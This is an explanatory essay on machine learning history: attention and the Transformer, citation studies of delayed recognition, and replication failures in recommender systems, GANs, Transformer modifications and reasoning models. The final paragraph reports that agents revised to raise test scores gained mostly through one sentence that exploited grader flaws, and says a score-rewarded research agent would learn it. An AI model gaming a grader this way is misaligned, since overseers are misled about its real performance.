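Suppose the system is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "chat". If the three English words score 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so about two thirds of the average comes from "cat". The system learns to score words without being told which ones correspond, because every step is differentiable and backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the system.

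Bahdanau and colleagues compared English-to-French translation systems with and without attention, training both on sentences of up to 50 words. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with human versions out of 100. The score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 with attention, and quality no longer collapsed on long sentences. The system with attention also read each sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for all of the gain. After longer training, this system roughly matched Moses, an established non-neural system, on sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, but it still scored lower than Moses on the full test.

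"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" introduced attention in 2014 and reported a large gain in translation on an accepted test. Other groups could add attention to systems they already had. The 1997 LSTM paper had offered nothing comparable. Within months of the 2014 paper, researchers were using attention to caption photographs, and in 2015 they applied it to speech recognition. Google's 2016 translation system combined stacks of LSTMs with attention. The 2014 paper also drew on the LSTM, since its recurrent networks used a simplified relative of the LSTM's cell that Cho and colleagues had introduced that year.

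### Fast weights and the dispute over precursors

Mechanisms similar to attention existed before 2014. In 2013 Graves described a network that turned text into synthetic handwriting by taking a weighted average over the letters near its current position in the text. This window of letters could only move forward, which suits handwriting but not translation, where word order often changes.

A more contested relative dates from 1991. Raschka, in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, includes it in his notes on the history of language models, under the title *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories: An Alternative to Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*. Schmidhuber was the author, and his title already proposed replacing recurrence. One network, which learns slowly, writes into the weights of another, which change with every input. For each input the slow network produces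 two patterns, which researchers now call a key and a value. It multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the results to a table of fast weights. Presenting the table with a third pattern, a query q, gives

*output = (k₁·q)v₁ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ*

where k·q measures how well a key matches the query. This is a weighted sum like the one in attention, but it uses the raw matches as weights. With matches of 0, 1 and 2, the three values have weights of 0, 1 and 2, where softmax would give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that the 1991 scheme is formally equivalent to linearised attention, a simplified form without the softmax step.

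Leaving out softmax matters because the table has a fixed size. Suppose each key contains two numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives the table [5, 7], and the query (0, 1) correctly returns 7. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the table to [11, 15], and the same query now returns 15. With two-number keys, the table can hold only two items without interference. Schlag and colleagues identified this kind of limit in the linearised attention of their time. Their remedy was to store only the difference between the new value and what the table already returned for that key. In the example, the query would then return 8.12, which is much closer to the correct value of 7.

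Ordinary attention keeps every key and value separately, so a new item never overwrites an old one. Its memory therefore grows with the length of the text. Linearised attention avoids this growth, but *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber) describes it as equivalent to a recurrent sequence processor with a fixed-size state. The 1991 scheme was therefore closer to the recurrent networks it was meant to replace than its title suggests.

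In *Munich 1991*, Schmidhuber calls the scheme "the first kind of Transformer", though he distinguishes it from the later "normalized quadratic" version. In a commentary, akmaier agrees that the connection is more than an analogy made in hindsight, but asks readers in the subtitle not to erase the decades that made the 1991 ideas work at scale.

Schmidhuber's part in writing the proof hardly matters, because anyone can check the algebra. But the proof covers only one operation, without softmax, while "Transformer" normally means a whole design in which that operation includes softmax. There is also little sign that the fast-weights work directly influenced later work on attention. Neither the 2014 translation paper nor the 2017 Transformer paper cites it, and Schlag and colleagues published their proof when Transformers already dominated language modelling. Schmidhuber deserves credit for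 a close relative of attention 23 years early, but attention would probably have arrived at the same time without him.

### What the Transformer added

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed recurrence from a translation system in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In their design, the Transformer, each word draws on the other words in its sentence. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each word, and scores each pair of words by matching one word's query with the other's key. Softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the values. The network first divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, because long keys would otherwise produce large scores and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. The gradient would then almost disappear, bringing back the problem of faint error signals. The standard model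 repeats this process eight times in parallel in each layer so that different copies can pick up different relationships.

Averaging ignores order, so attention alone would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a signal for each word's position. They also placed ordinary layers between the attention layers and added each layer's input to its output. These residual connections give the error signal a path with a multiplier of 1 from layer to layer, much as the LSTM's cell does from step to step.

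The Transformer's main advantage over recurrent networks was speed. A recurrent network cannot process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, which leaves much of a GPU idle. During training, a Transformer handles all positions at once. It also connects any two words in a single step, so an error signal between words 100 places apart does not risk fading over 100 multiplications. The drawback is that each layer must make 10,000 comparisons for a text of 100 words and a million for one of 1,000.

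The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier result, after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The standard model trained in only twelve hours and also beat all previously published results.

Interest in dropping recurrence had been growing for about a year. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their model matched or beat the best systems with about a tenth as many weights. In May 2017 a group at Facebook replaced recurrence in translation with convolution but kept attention.

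Hardware explains little of the wait from 2014 to 2017. To compare training compute, Vaswani and colleagues assumed that their GPUs performed 9.5 trillion operations a second, against 3.7 trillion for the K40, a chip on sale since 2013. At those speeds, eight K40s could have trained the standard model in about 31 hours. But the model also used residual connections, which in this form date from 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range and dates from 2016. Recurrent networks with attention were also improving every year, so few people had a pressing reason to remove the recurrence.

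The Transformer's 2017 scores did not prove that recurrence was inferior. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Mia Chen, Orhan Firat and colleagues at Google added many of the newer techniques, including several from the Transformer, to a recurrent translation system, which then outscored the Transformer on English-to-French and English-to-German. Part of the Transformer's lead had therefore come from something other than removing recurrence, but the recurrent system still had to process words in order.

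Transformers quickly replaced LSTMs in language tasks. According to 1Cademy's teaching page *LSTM-Based RNN Architecture*, LSTMs dominated sequence learning from 2011 until the Transformer began its rise in 2017. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT both used Transformers for general language tasks. LSTMs remained in use longer in game-playing systems. OpenAI Five, which learned to beat human experts at the video game Dota 2 in 2018, had 84% of its parameters in an LSTM, according to Schmidhuber's lecture. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft player, combined an LSTM with a Transformer.

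### Dating an idea that later work changes

The lags below are measured using prominent results and products as rough signs of wide agreement. As with backpropagation, the lags depend on what counts as the idea.

| Idea | Published | Sign of recognition | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant path for error | Hochreiter's thesis, 1991 | Handwriting contests, 2009 | 18 |
| LSTM with two gates | Journal paper, 1997 | Handwriting contests, 2009 | 12 |
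| LSTM with forget gate | Journal paper, 2000 | Handwriting contests, 2009 | 9 |
| Attention added to recurrence | Translation paper, 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 |
| Attention in place of recurrence | Transformer paper, 2017 | GPT and BERT, 2018 | 1 |

The LSTMs that won contests in 2009 used a forget gate and CTC, neither of which existed in 1997. Measuring a twelve-year delay from the 1997 paper therefore treats these additions as refinements, though the original cell might never have won anything without them. If the delay is measured from 2000, when the forget gate was published, the original paper gets no credit for the part that every later version kept. The verdict also depends on when the LSTM is judged. In 2002, an evaluator would have seen good results on artificial tasks and a useful repair, the forget gate. By 2016 the LSTM was the leading network for speech and translation,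 and a few years later it was losing ground. The principle behind the cell outlived its use in translation, because residual connections give Transformers a similar path for error signals. A reward based only on the number of LSTMs in use would not have reflected this.

Attention raises a different difficulty, because early experiments could measure only part of its value. By 2015 anyone could estimate its value as a component by comparing translation systems with and without it. But nobody could tell from that comparison that attention could replace the recurrent networks around it, because somebody first had to design a network that worked without them. A reward given in 2016 that was about right for the component would therefore have been far too low once later work was counted.

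A research agent that proposed dropping recurrence in 2016 could have tested the idea in a few days. But it would have had to get the position signals, the residual connections and the learning rate right. If it had got any of these wrong on its first attempt, the result would probably have been poor, and rewarding the agent based on that result would have trained it to keep recurrence.

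## How common is delayed recognition when citations are counted?

Backpropagation and the LSTM took years to gain wide recognition, but their stories are told because both ideas eventually succeeded. Such cases can't show how often researchers overlook a good idea. Citation databases cover millions of papers, most of them forgotten, so they can be used to estimate the rate. Estimates range from less than one paper in a thousand to several in a hundred, largely because the studies define delay differently and divide by different totals. No good census exists for machine learning since 2012.

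### Garfield's cases and van Raan's thresholds

Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, wrote about delayed recognition for more than two decades. As Mir and Ausloos (2025) recount in *Forsaking your own*, he asked readers of his magazine *Current Contents* to nominate neglected papers, then checked the nominations against citation records. By 1990 he had a numerical test, which a paper met if it had no more than ten citations at age ten and ten times as many at age twenty. Garfield later grew sceptical. In 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research gets plenty of citations within three to five years.

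That same year Anthony van Raan, of Leiden University, named such papers "sleeping beauties" and proposed three ways to measure them. The length of sleep is the number of years in which a paper gets few citations. The depth of sleep is its average number of citations a year during that time, and the intensity of awakening is its yearly average over the next few years.

Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, give the example of a paper with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10, 15, 11 and 10 citations in its first twelve years. It averages 0.2 citations a year over the first five years and 8 a year over the next five, so it passes a test that requires an average of at most 1 in the first period and at least 5 in the second. It would also pass if the quiet period had to last six or seven years, so adding up the numbers of papers found for different quiet periods would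 count some papers several times.

The number of papers found depends heavily on the citation thresholds. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports 389 physics papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years, then averaged at least 5 a year for the next ten. Raising that minimum from 5 to 10 left 41 papers, raising it to 20 left 7, and raising it to 50 left none.

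Two reasonable tests can also give different results for the same paper. Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield himself. That is too many to count as delayed recognition under his own test, which includes self-citations. Van Raan's test excludes them, and Mir and Ausloos use it to classify the article as a sleeping beauty that awoke in 2007.

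### A score without a threshold

*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the yes-or-no test with a score, the beauty coefficient B. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, B measures how far the citations fall below a straight line drawn from the year of publication to the year with the most citations.

Let cₜ be the number of citations t years after publication, and suppose the paper reaches its highest yearly count, p, in year T. The height of the line in year t is

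*ℓₜ = c₀ + (p − c₀) × t / T*

and the score is

*B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from t = 0 to t = T*

Each shortfall is divided by max(1, cₜ), which is that year's citations, or 1 if there were none. The same shortfall therefore counts for less in a year when the paper received several citations. The calculation for a paper with yearly citations of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10 is as follows.

| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Contribution to B |
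|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to B = 8.25. A paper with 0, 8 and 10 citations in successive years is 3 citations above its line in year 1, so its score is −3/8, or −0.375. A paper whose citations grow along the line scores zero. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the point farthest from the line, which in the table is year 3, just before the jump.

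They calculated B for the 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database, that dated from 1900 to 2011 and had at least one citation. Most scores were low and a few were enormous, with no gap between the two and no typical value. Because no score naturally separates sleeping beauties from other papers, the number of sleeping beauties depends on the chosen cut-off, as Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020) observe in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*. More recently, Yadav, Scholz and Pervin, in *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science*, criticized the existing coefficients for giving inconsistent values and proposed another.

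Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, has one of the highest scores, 3,978, and an awakening year of 2002. But Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in 1933 and named it, and researchers used it for decades before they began citing Pearson. The 101 years between the paper's publication and its awakening are therefore a poor measure of how long the idea took to be recognised.

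Thirteen of the fifteen papers with the highest scores awoke between 1994 and 2007. This is partly an effect of the method, since the longest sleeps in a database that ends in 2011 have to end late. The scientific literature was also growing, which gave every old paper more chances to be cited.

### Why one count is a thousand times rarer than another

Ke and colleagues call sleeping beauties far from exceptional, but van Raan and Winnink's figures for medicine make them look very rare. Among medical papers published between 1980 and 2007, van Raan and Winnink found 5,247 that averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4,281,407 papers started just as slowly but never reached the higher rate. Roughly one in a thousand of the medical papers that started this way therefore became sleeping beauties. In the most recent data, doubling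 the length of sleep cut the number of sleeping beauties to about an eighth.

The two studies hardly disagree about the facts, but they measure delayed recognition differently. Van Raan and Winnink's example paper, which peaked at 15 citations, has a B of about 24.6. It easily passes the Leiden test, yet more than 200,000 papers in the 2015 study had more delayed recognition as measured by B, since the top 1% all scored above 33. A paper with a moderate number of early citations can have a high B if its later peak is high enough, whereas the Leiden test excludes any paper with more than a few early citations, regardless of its peak.

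How common delayed recognition appears depends as much on the choice of total as on the definition. A paper with a slow start has a one in a thousand chance of awakening, but somebody worried about missing important work would want to know how many important papers had a slow start. Van Raan and Winnink's figures give a rough answer for medical papers published in 2000. They found 343 sleeping beauties with a five-year sleep, and 57% of these ended up among the most-cited tenth of that year's papers. That tenth contains about 29,000 papers, so roughly one in 150 of them had been a sleeping beauty. This share is still small, but it is several times the first figure, and it leaves out papers that started slowly but not slowly enough to count as sleeping beauties.

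### Could chance explain the awakenings?

A paper might gain delayed recognition by luck. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury model authors who ignore quality and instead pick a few random papers from the previous year, cite them, and copy some of their references. Because about a tenth of all references go to the previous year's papers, each citation an older paper gets this year leads to an average of 0.9 citations next year, so most papers are cited less over time.

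But 0.9 is an average. In the model, a paper with one citation this year has a 37% chance of getting exactly one next year, so about one such paper in 23,000 would get exactly one a year for the next ten years. Among millions of papers, a few will have a long quiet spell followed by a lucky burst. Simkin and Roychowdhury first describe one such paper from their simulation as an important discovery that came too early, then reveal that its citations came from the random model.

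One curve shows that chance can produce a sleeping beauty, but not how often or how extreme. Ke and colleagues tested two other kinds of chance on 384,649 physics papers. In the first test, they repeatedly swapped the targets of randomly chosen citations, keeping each paper's citation total the same and never letting a paper cite later work. The highest B was 30, whereas a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. In the second, new papers cited old ones in proportion to the citations the old ones already had. The highest scores were again far below the real ones.

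These tests do not refute the copying model. Under both of Ke and colleagues' rules, a citation this year does little to bring more citations next year, whereas copying from recent papers can set off a burst of them. A better test, which neither group ran, would apply the copying model to the physics papers and compare the resulting distribution of B with the real one.

In the copying model, however, a paper that goes a whole year without a citation is never cited again, because no recent reference list contains it for anyone to copy. Yet van Raan found 52 physics papers that had no citations for five years, excluding self-citations, and then averaged at least five a year over the next two. Copying could explain these only if self-citations, or citations missing from the database, kept the papers in recent reference lists. Luck is therefore a plausible explanation for some mild sleeping beauties,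 but probably not for the extreme ones. Where luck is the explanation, two papers of equal merit can have very different citation counts, so a reward based on those counts would partly reward luck.

### Counts for computer science and machine learning

*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a count for machine learning. It covers 178,383 computer science papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011, with each paper's yearly citation counts smoothed over five years. It defines a sleeping beauty as a paper whose smoothed count stayed below 20% of its eventual peak throughout its first ten years. 5,086 of the papers, or 2.85%, met this definition.

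Sleeping beauties were more common among highly cited papers. A quarter of the sleeping beauties had at least 100 citations, compared with less than 11% of all the papers. Sleeping beauties therefore made up at least 6% of the papers with 100 citations or more.

Dey and colleagues also calculated the share of all papers in each sub-field, including those with few citations, that became sleeping beauties. Machine learning and pattern recognition had an unremarkable share of 0.23%, compared with 0.21% for artificial intelligence and 0.27% for natural language and speech. Algorithms and theory had the highest share, at 0.69%.

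| Study | Field | Definition | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Raan and Winnink | Medicine | At most 1 citation a year for 5 years, then at least 5 a year for 5 | 5,247 | 1.2 per 1,000 papers with the same slow start |
| Van Raan | Engineering and computer science | At most 1 a year for 10 years, then at least 5 a year for 10 | 367 | 0.3 per 1,000 papers with the same slow start |
| Dey and colleagues | Computer science | Below 20% of own peak for 10 years | 5,086 | 28.5 per 1,000 papers with at least 20 citations |
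| Dey and colleagues | Machine learning | Below 20% of own peak for 10 years | About 260 | 2.3 per 1,000 machine learning papers |

The two rates for computer science differ by a factor of about 90. Van Raan's search also relied on journal categories, which poorly suit a field that publishes mostly at conferences. But the definition can change the count greatly even when the papers are the same. When Dey and colleagues applied two other published methods to their collection, one labelled 38,570 papers as sleeping beauties and the other labelled 169,209, or 95% of the total. The set of 38,570 contained only 465 of the original 5,086.

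Data errors can also make papers look like sleeping beauties. One of the six examples that Dey and colleagues list is a paper on "differentiated services", a way of managing internet traffic, dated 1978. The well-known document of that title came out in 1998. The error may be only in the printed table, but if the database also had the wrong year, the paper's twenty-year sleep never happened. Automatic searches for papers with long periods of few citations are bound to pick up papers with wrong dates.

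The larger problem is that the study's citation data end in 2011, a year before AlexNet. It therefore misses the period when deep learning took over, and its machine learning examples are older, such as a 1962 paper on recognising shapes. Nobody seems to have published yearly citation counts, all made the same way, for even a small set of more recent papers that includes both quickly and slowly recognised ones.

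Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step, would be an obvious choice for such a set. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, but wide interest came only after Jonathan Ho and colleagues used them to produce high-quality images in 2020. As an invented example, suppose a paper like the 2015 one got 20 citations a year for five years, then 100, 500 and 2,000 in the next three. It would fail Van Raan's test because 20 citations a year is far too many for a deep sleep, and Dey and colleagues' test because it passed 20% of its peak within ten years. Its B, however, would be about 157, well inside the top 1% of Ke and colleagues' papers. Five years of modest interest may be a serious delay in a fast-moving field, but of the three measures, only B would detect it.

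### How growth distorts the record

Machine learning has grown so quickly that raw citation counts are hard to interpret. Nguyen and Eger (2024) report in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* that the number of machine learning papers submitted each year to arXiv, the main preprint server, rose about twentyfold between 2013 and 2022. A paper that had one citation in 2013 and kept the same share of the field's citations would have 20 in 2022. The field's growth alone would give it a B of about 8.9, which is higher than the score of the paper in the worked example, whose citations jumped suddenly. Dividing each year's citations by the field's total for that year would remove this effect. Ke and colleagues did not do so, and they warn that comparing scores between disciplines or periods may be misleading.

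Reference lists, by contrast, seem to show that machine learning researchers are neglecting older work. Nguyen and Eger found that the average age of the works cited in machine learning papers fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 7.6 in 2022. In natural language processing (NLP), it fell from 10.9 to 6.2, while in data structures and algorithms it rose slightly. The machine learning figures are less reliable than the others because failed database queries left Nguyen and Eger with only about half of the papers in that category.

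They attribute the fall to how quickly new results in these fields make old ones out of date. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers and also found the strongest declines in NLP and machine learning. The trend remained when they controlled for growth in the number of papers, so they concluded that this growth was not directly responsible. Both conclusions could be right, since a field's methods can go out of date faster than its number of papers grows.

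Neither result shows how citations to an individual paper change as it ages. Simkin and Roychowdhury explain the difference using older data. In the reference lists of a single year, ten-year-old papers appeared a third as often as two-year-old papers, but papers followed from publication got only 1.3 times fewer citations at age ten than at age two. The literature had grown by a factor of 2.3 over those eight years, so there were fewer old papers to cite. The gap between the two measures should be larger in machine learning, where the literature has grown much faster. Growth can therefore make old work look neglected in reference lists even when the citation counts of individual old papers are rising.

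Even after a perfect correction for growth, a citation record can show when a paper became popular but not whether it deserved to be popular sooner. Only someone who understands the work can judge that. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) describes the same difficulty with citational amnesia, which it defines as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. It says nobody can measure this tendency directly, because deciding what is "enough", "relevant" or "good" takes an expert.

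### Versions, missing citations and famous cases

A machine learning paper often appears as a preprint, then at a conference and sometimes in a journal. If a database keeps a separate record for each version, it divides the citations between them, and a paper can seem to have been ignored when people were citing its preprint. If the database combines the versions under the latest date, it shortens the measured delay. The LSTM's delay could be measured from 1995, 1996 or 1997, depending on the version. Databases also differ in what they cover. Garfield's 1980 article had 45 citations in one database, 93 in another and 205 in a third on the same day in 2025. The fivefold spread in the LSTM's yearly citations shows that this problem affects famous papers too.

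Some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing them. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that hardly any papers that use Euler's Gamma function, a standard tool of mathematics, cite Euler. Most people who train a neural network today use backpropagation through a software library and feel no need to cite the 1986 paper. Citations to such an idea can level off or fall while its use continues to grow.

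Counting citations one paper at a time also misses ideas that matter mainly in combination. Zhao and colleagues looked at about 940 million pairs of papers that had appeared together in a reference list. Of the 51,613 pairs popular enough to study, 1,196 had a quiet period of at least ten years before other papers began citing the two together often. Only 128 of the 1,267 papers in those pairs were sleeping beauties themselves, so a search of single papers would have missed the rest.

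Famous cases are the least reliable evidence of how common delay is. Garfield's readers could nominate a neglected paper only if somebody had eventually noticed it. The best-known stories in machine learning were selected the same way, and a long delay also makes a better story. A study of statistics papers by Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024; a different Ke), *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, has a milder form of this problem. It calculated B only for the 300 papers with the highest citation peaks out of 83,331. One of the top scorers was the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method for picking out the few variables that matter in a prediction. Calculating B for highly cited papers is a good way to find successful papers that started slowly, but it cannot show how many papers with a slow start succeed.

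A census of delayed recognition in machine learning would have to start with every paper in the field from a given year, combine the versions of each paper, adjust for the growth of the field and follow the citations for at least a decade. It would still miss good ideas that nobody has noticed yet, because their citation records look the same as those of bad ones.

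## How often have celebrated machine learning results failed to hold up?

Nobody knows how often celebrated results fail across the whole field of machine learning, because people mostly re-examine areas they already distrust. These failures are still easier to study than good ideas that nobody has noticed, because they leave published claims that others can check. Since about 2017, researchers have rechecked several popular areas, and in each, many reported gains shrank or disappeared. Often the inventors of a new method had tuned it more carefully than the baseline, the existing method they compared it with.

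"Failed" can mean several things. Suppose a paper reports that a new kind of layer raises a network's accuracy from 80% to 84%. Another group may be unable to reproduce the 84%, even with the original code. Or they may reproduce it but find that the old network also reaches 84% when tuned with equal care. The gain may be real in the original set-up but fail to transfer to other code, data or tasks. Or it may be real and general, but a better method later replaces the new layer.

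In all four cases, few people end up using the layer, so a reward based on use would be close to zero. But a research agent that proposed a sound layer that was later superseded made no mistake. If the gain vanished against a well-tuned baseline, the comparison was flawed, but the idea may still have been reasonable.

### Tuning the old method as hard as the new one

Every training run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of each learning step, that people choose before training begins. By 2017 several new recurrent designs had apparently overtaken the LSTM at predicting the next word of a text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to find good hyperparameters for the LSTM and two rivals, the recurrent highway network and a cell that a computer had found by searching through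 possible designs (NAS). The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design (24 to 28 million weights) | Best earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |

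All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved by more than ten points and moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it thoroughly, which is nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. Changing only the random starting point moved scores by about 0.4, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the NAS cell is small but probably real. On a second collection of text, the LSTM won by more. On a third, the designs were almost level, and the highway network's published score beat every score obtained by Melis and colleagues, who trained their models for only about a tenth as long.

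A fair comparison took a lot of computation because the tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find the best settings for one LSTM. Few researchers would run that many trials for a method they hoped to beat.

Much the same happened with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions on four sets of images in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tried 100 random settings for each version on each set, then retrained with the best setting 50 times from different starting points. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original 2014 paper. A version that looked bad could beat a good one if more settings were tried for it.

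In Lucic and colleagues' own results, the newer Wasserstein GAN did better than this conclusion suggests. Its average score beat the non-saturating GAN's on all four datasets, by a wide margin on two of them. A refinement of it did best on photographs of faces but was among the worst on handwritten digits. The ranking therefore depended on the dataset, and an author who tested on only one could easily have picked one that favoured their method. Lucic and colleagues also used nearly the same network design throughout, and they accept that larger networks and sharper images might reveal bigger differences.

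Unequal tuning can produce a winner even when two methods are identical. Suppose that each new choice of settings gives a score drawn from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five tries will be 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 100 tries will be 5.0 points above it. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and five for the baseline will therefore report an average gain of 2.7 points. Part of such a gain can last, because some settings really are better, but the rest is luck and disappears when somebody runs the winner again. Statisticians call the lucky part the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections for it by checking whether each at least gives the right sign for the difference between a tuned system and its default version.

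### Luck in the starting point

A number called the random seed determines the random choices made while training a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. Although the groups differed only in their seeds, their averages were so far apart that, by a standard statistical test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.0016. This was a single split, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

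Differences in code also mattered. With networks of the same size, three public implementations of one algorithm scored about 4,200, 2,800 and 1,600 on the running task. Anyone who used the third as a baseline could have claimed a large advance just by writing competent code. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed.

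### When simple methods win

Recommender systems had long predicted what a person would like from the choices of similar people, and from about 2015 researchers published many neural networks for the same job. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 such methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods could often beat six of the seven. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found the same for 11 of 12 reproducible methods published between 2015 and 2018. None of the complex networks was consistently better than older learning methods. These studies are unusual in separating methods that the researchers could not reproduce from methods that they could reproduce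 but that had beaten only weak competing methods.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a computer can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. Over about four years, papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of much older methods. Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) and found that the improvement was marginal at best. Some newer papers had compared their results with those of papers that used weaker underlying networks, and many had used the test images to decide when to stop training.

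The problem persists. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or webs of citations. He found that 67.1% of the papers he analysed included at least one result for which another paper had already reported a significantly better value with the same method. That figure overstates the problem, because the papers average about 31 results each and Ritzert did not correct for testing so many. If each result had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, roughly half the papers would contain one by luck alone. The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a method's reported score with its best known score closed at least half the distance to the leading method. However, some of the scores may come from incompatible tests, which the extraction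 pipeline cannot always tell apart.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues investigated why practitioners still used nearly the original Transformer after three years of published improvements. They tested more than 40 modifications in one codebase with one training recipe and found that most gave no meaningful gain. They suggested that many modifications had depended on details of the code or tasks in which their inventors tested them. Using one recipe introduces a bias, because a recipe that suits the standard Transformer may not suit a modified one. But a modification that needs fresh tuning in every new setting is less useful to other people, even if it works.

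*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the test with 20 newer modifications. In models of 1.2 billion parameters, only two showed gains that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of modifications tested, and one of those failed to train in a larger model.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes concern language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, with a program checking their answers. A popular test is AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran many of these models ten times each under the same conditions. The OpenRS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In these reruns, its three models averaged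 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 for the model they started from, and none of the differences was significant.

Other results held up. DeepScaleR, which began from the same model, averaged 37.0 on AIME'24, and on the following year's problems it scored 30.3, against 22.3 for the starting model. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models that had received less training beforehand. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, improved from 64.3 to between 76 and 80 on MATH-500, a larger set of problems, with each of three methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore refuted several claims about reinforcement learning, but not that it can improve a model.

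Their figures also show how easily a single run can mislead. The starting model's score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With that much variation, a new model that is no better than the old one will still score at least five points higher about 23% of the time if each is run once. Suppose 100 groups each try one idea, ten of the ideas really add five points, the other 90 add nothing, and every group that sees a gain of at least five points publishes it. About five good ideas and 21 useless ones would be published, so about four in five of the published gains would be false, even without any cheating. If each group averaged ten runs per model, about five good ideas would still be published, but only about one useless one.

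Scores also depend on how a program finds the answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question correctly in an ordinary sentence, then gives the same answer inside a special box after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A program that checks only the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 science questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that read both forms measured 9.8.

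Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to the change in format. The estimate was 77% when independent language models read the same answers. But Lyu chose which programs to apply to which tests, and format accounted for almost none of the gain in a larger pair of models trained with a different recipe.

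In an essay on seven papers that had been popular on social media, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most reported starting scores for the original model that were well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original did when measured properly. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem with methods that repeatedly revise an AI agent to raise its test scores. In 27 cases where the reported gain was above three points, adding one sentence of instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a flaw in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format, so a research agent rewarded for its score on such a test would learn to write that sentence. Once the flaw was repaired, the large gains vanished.

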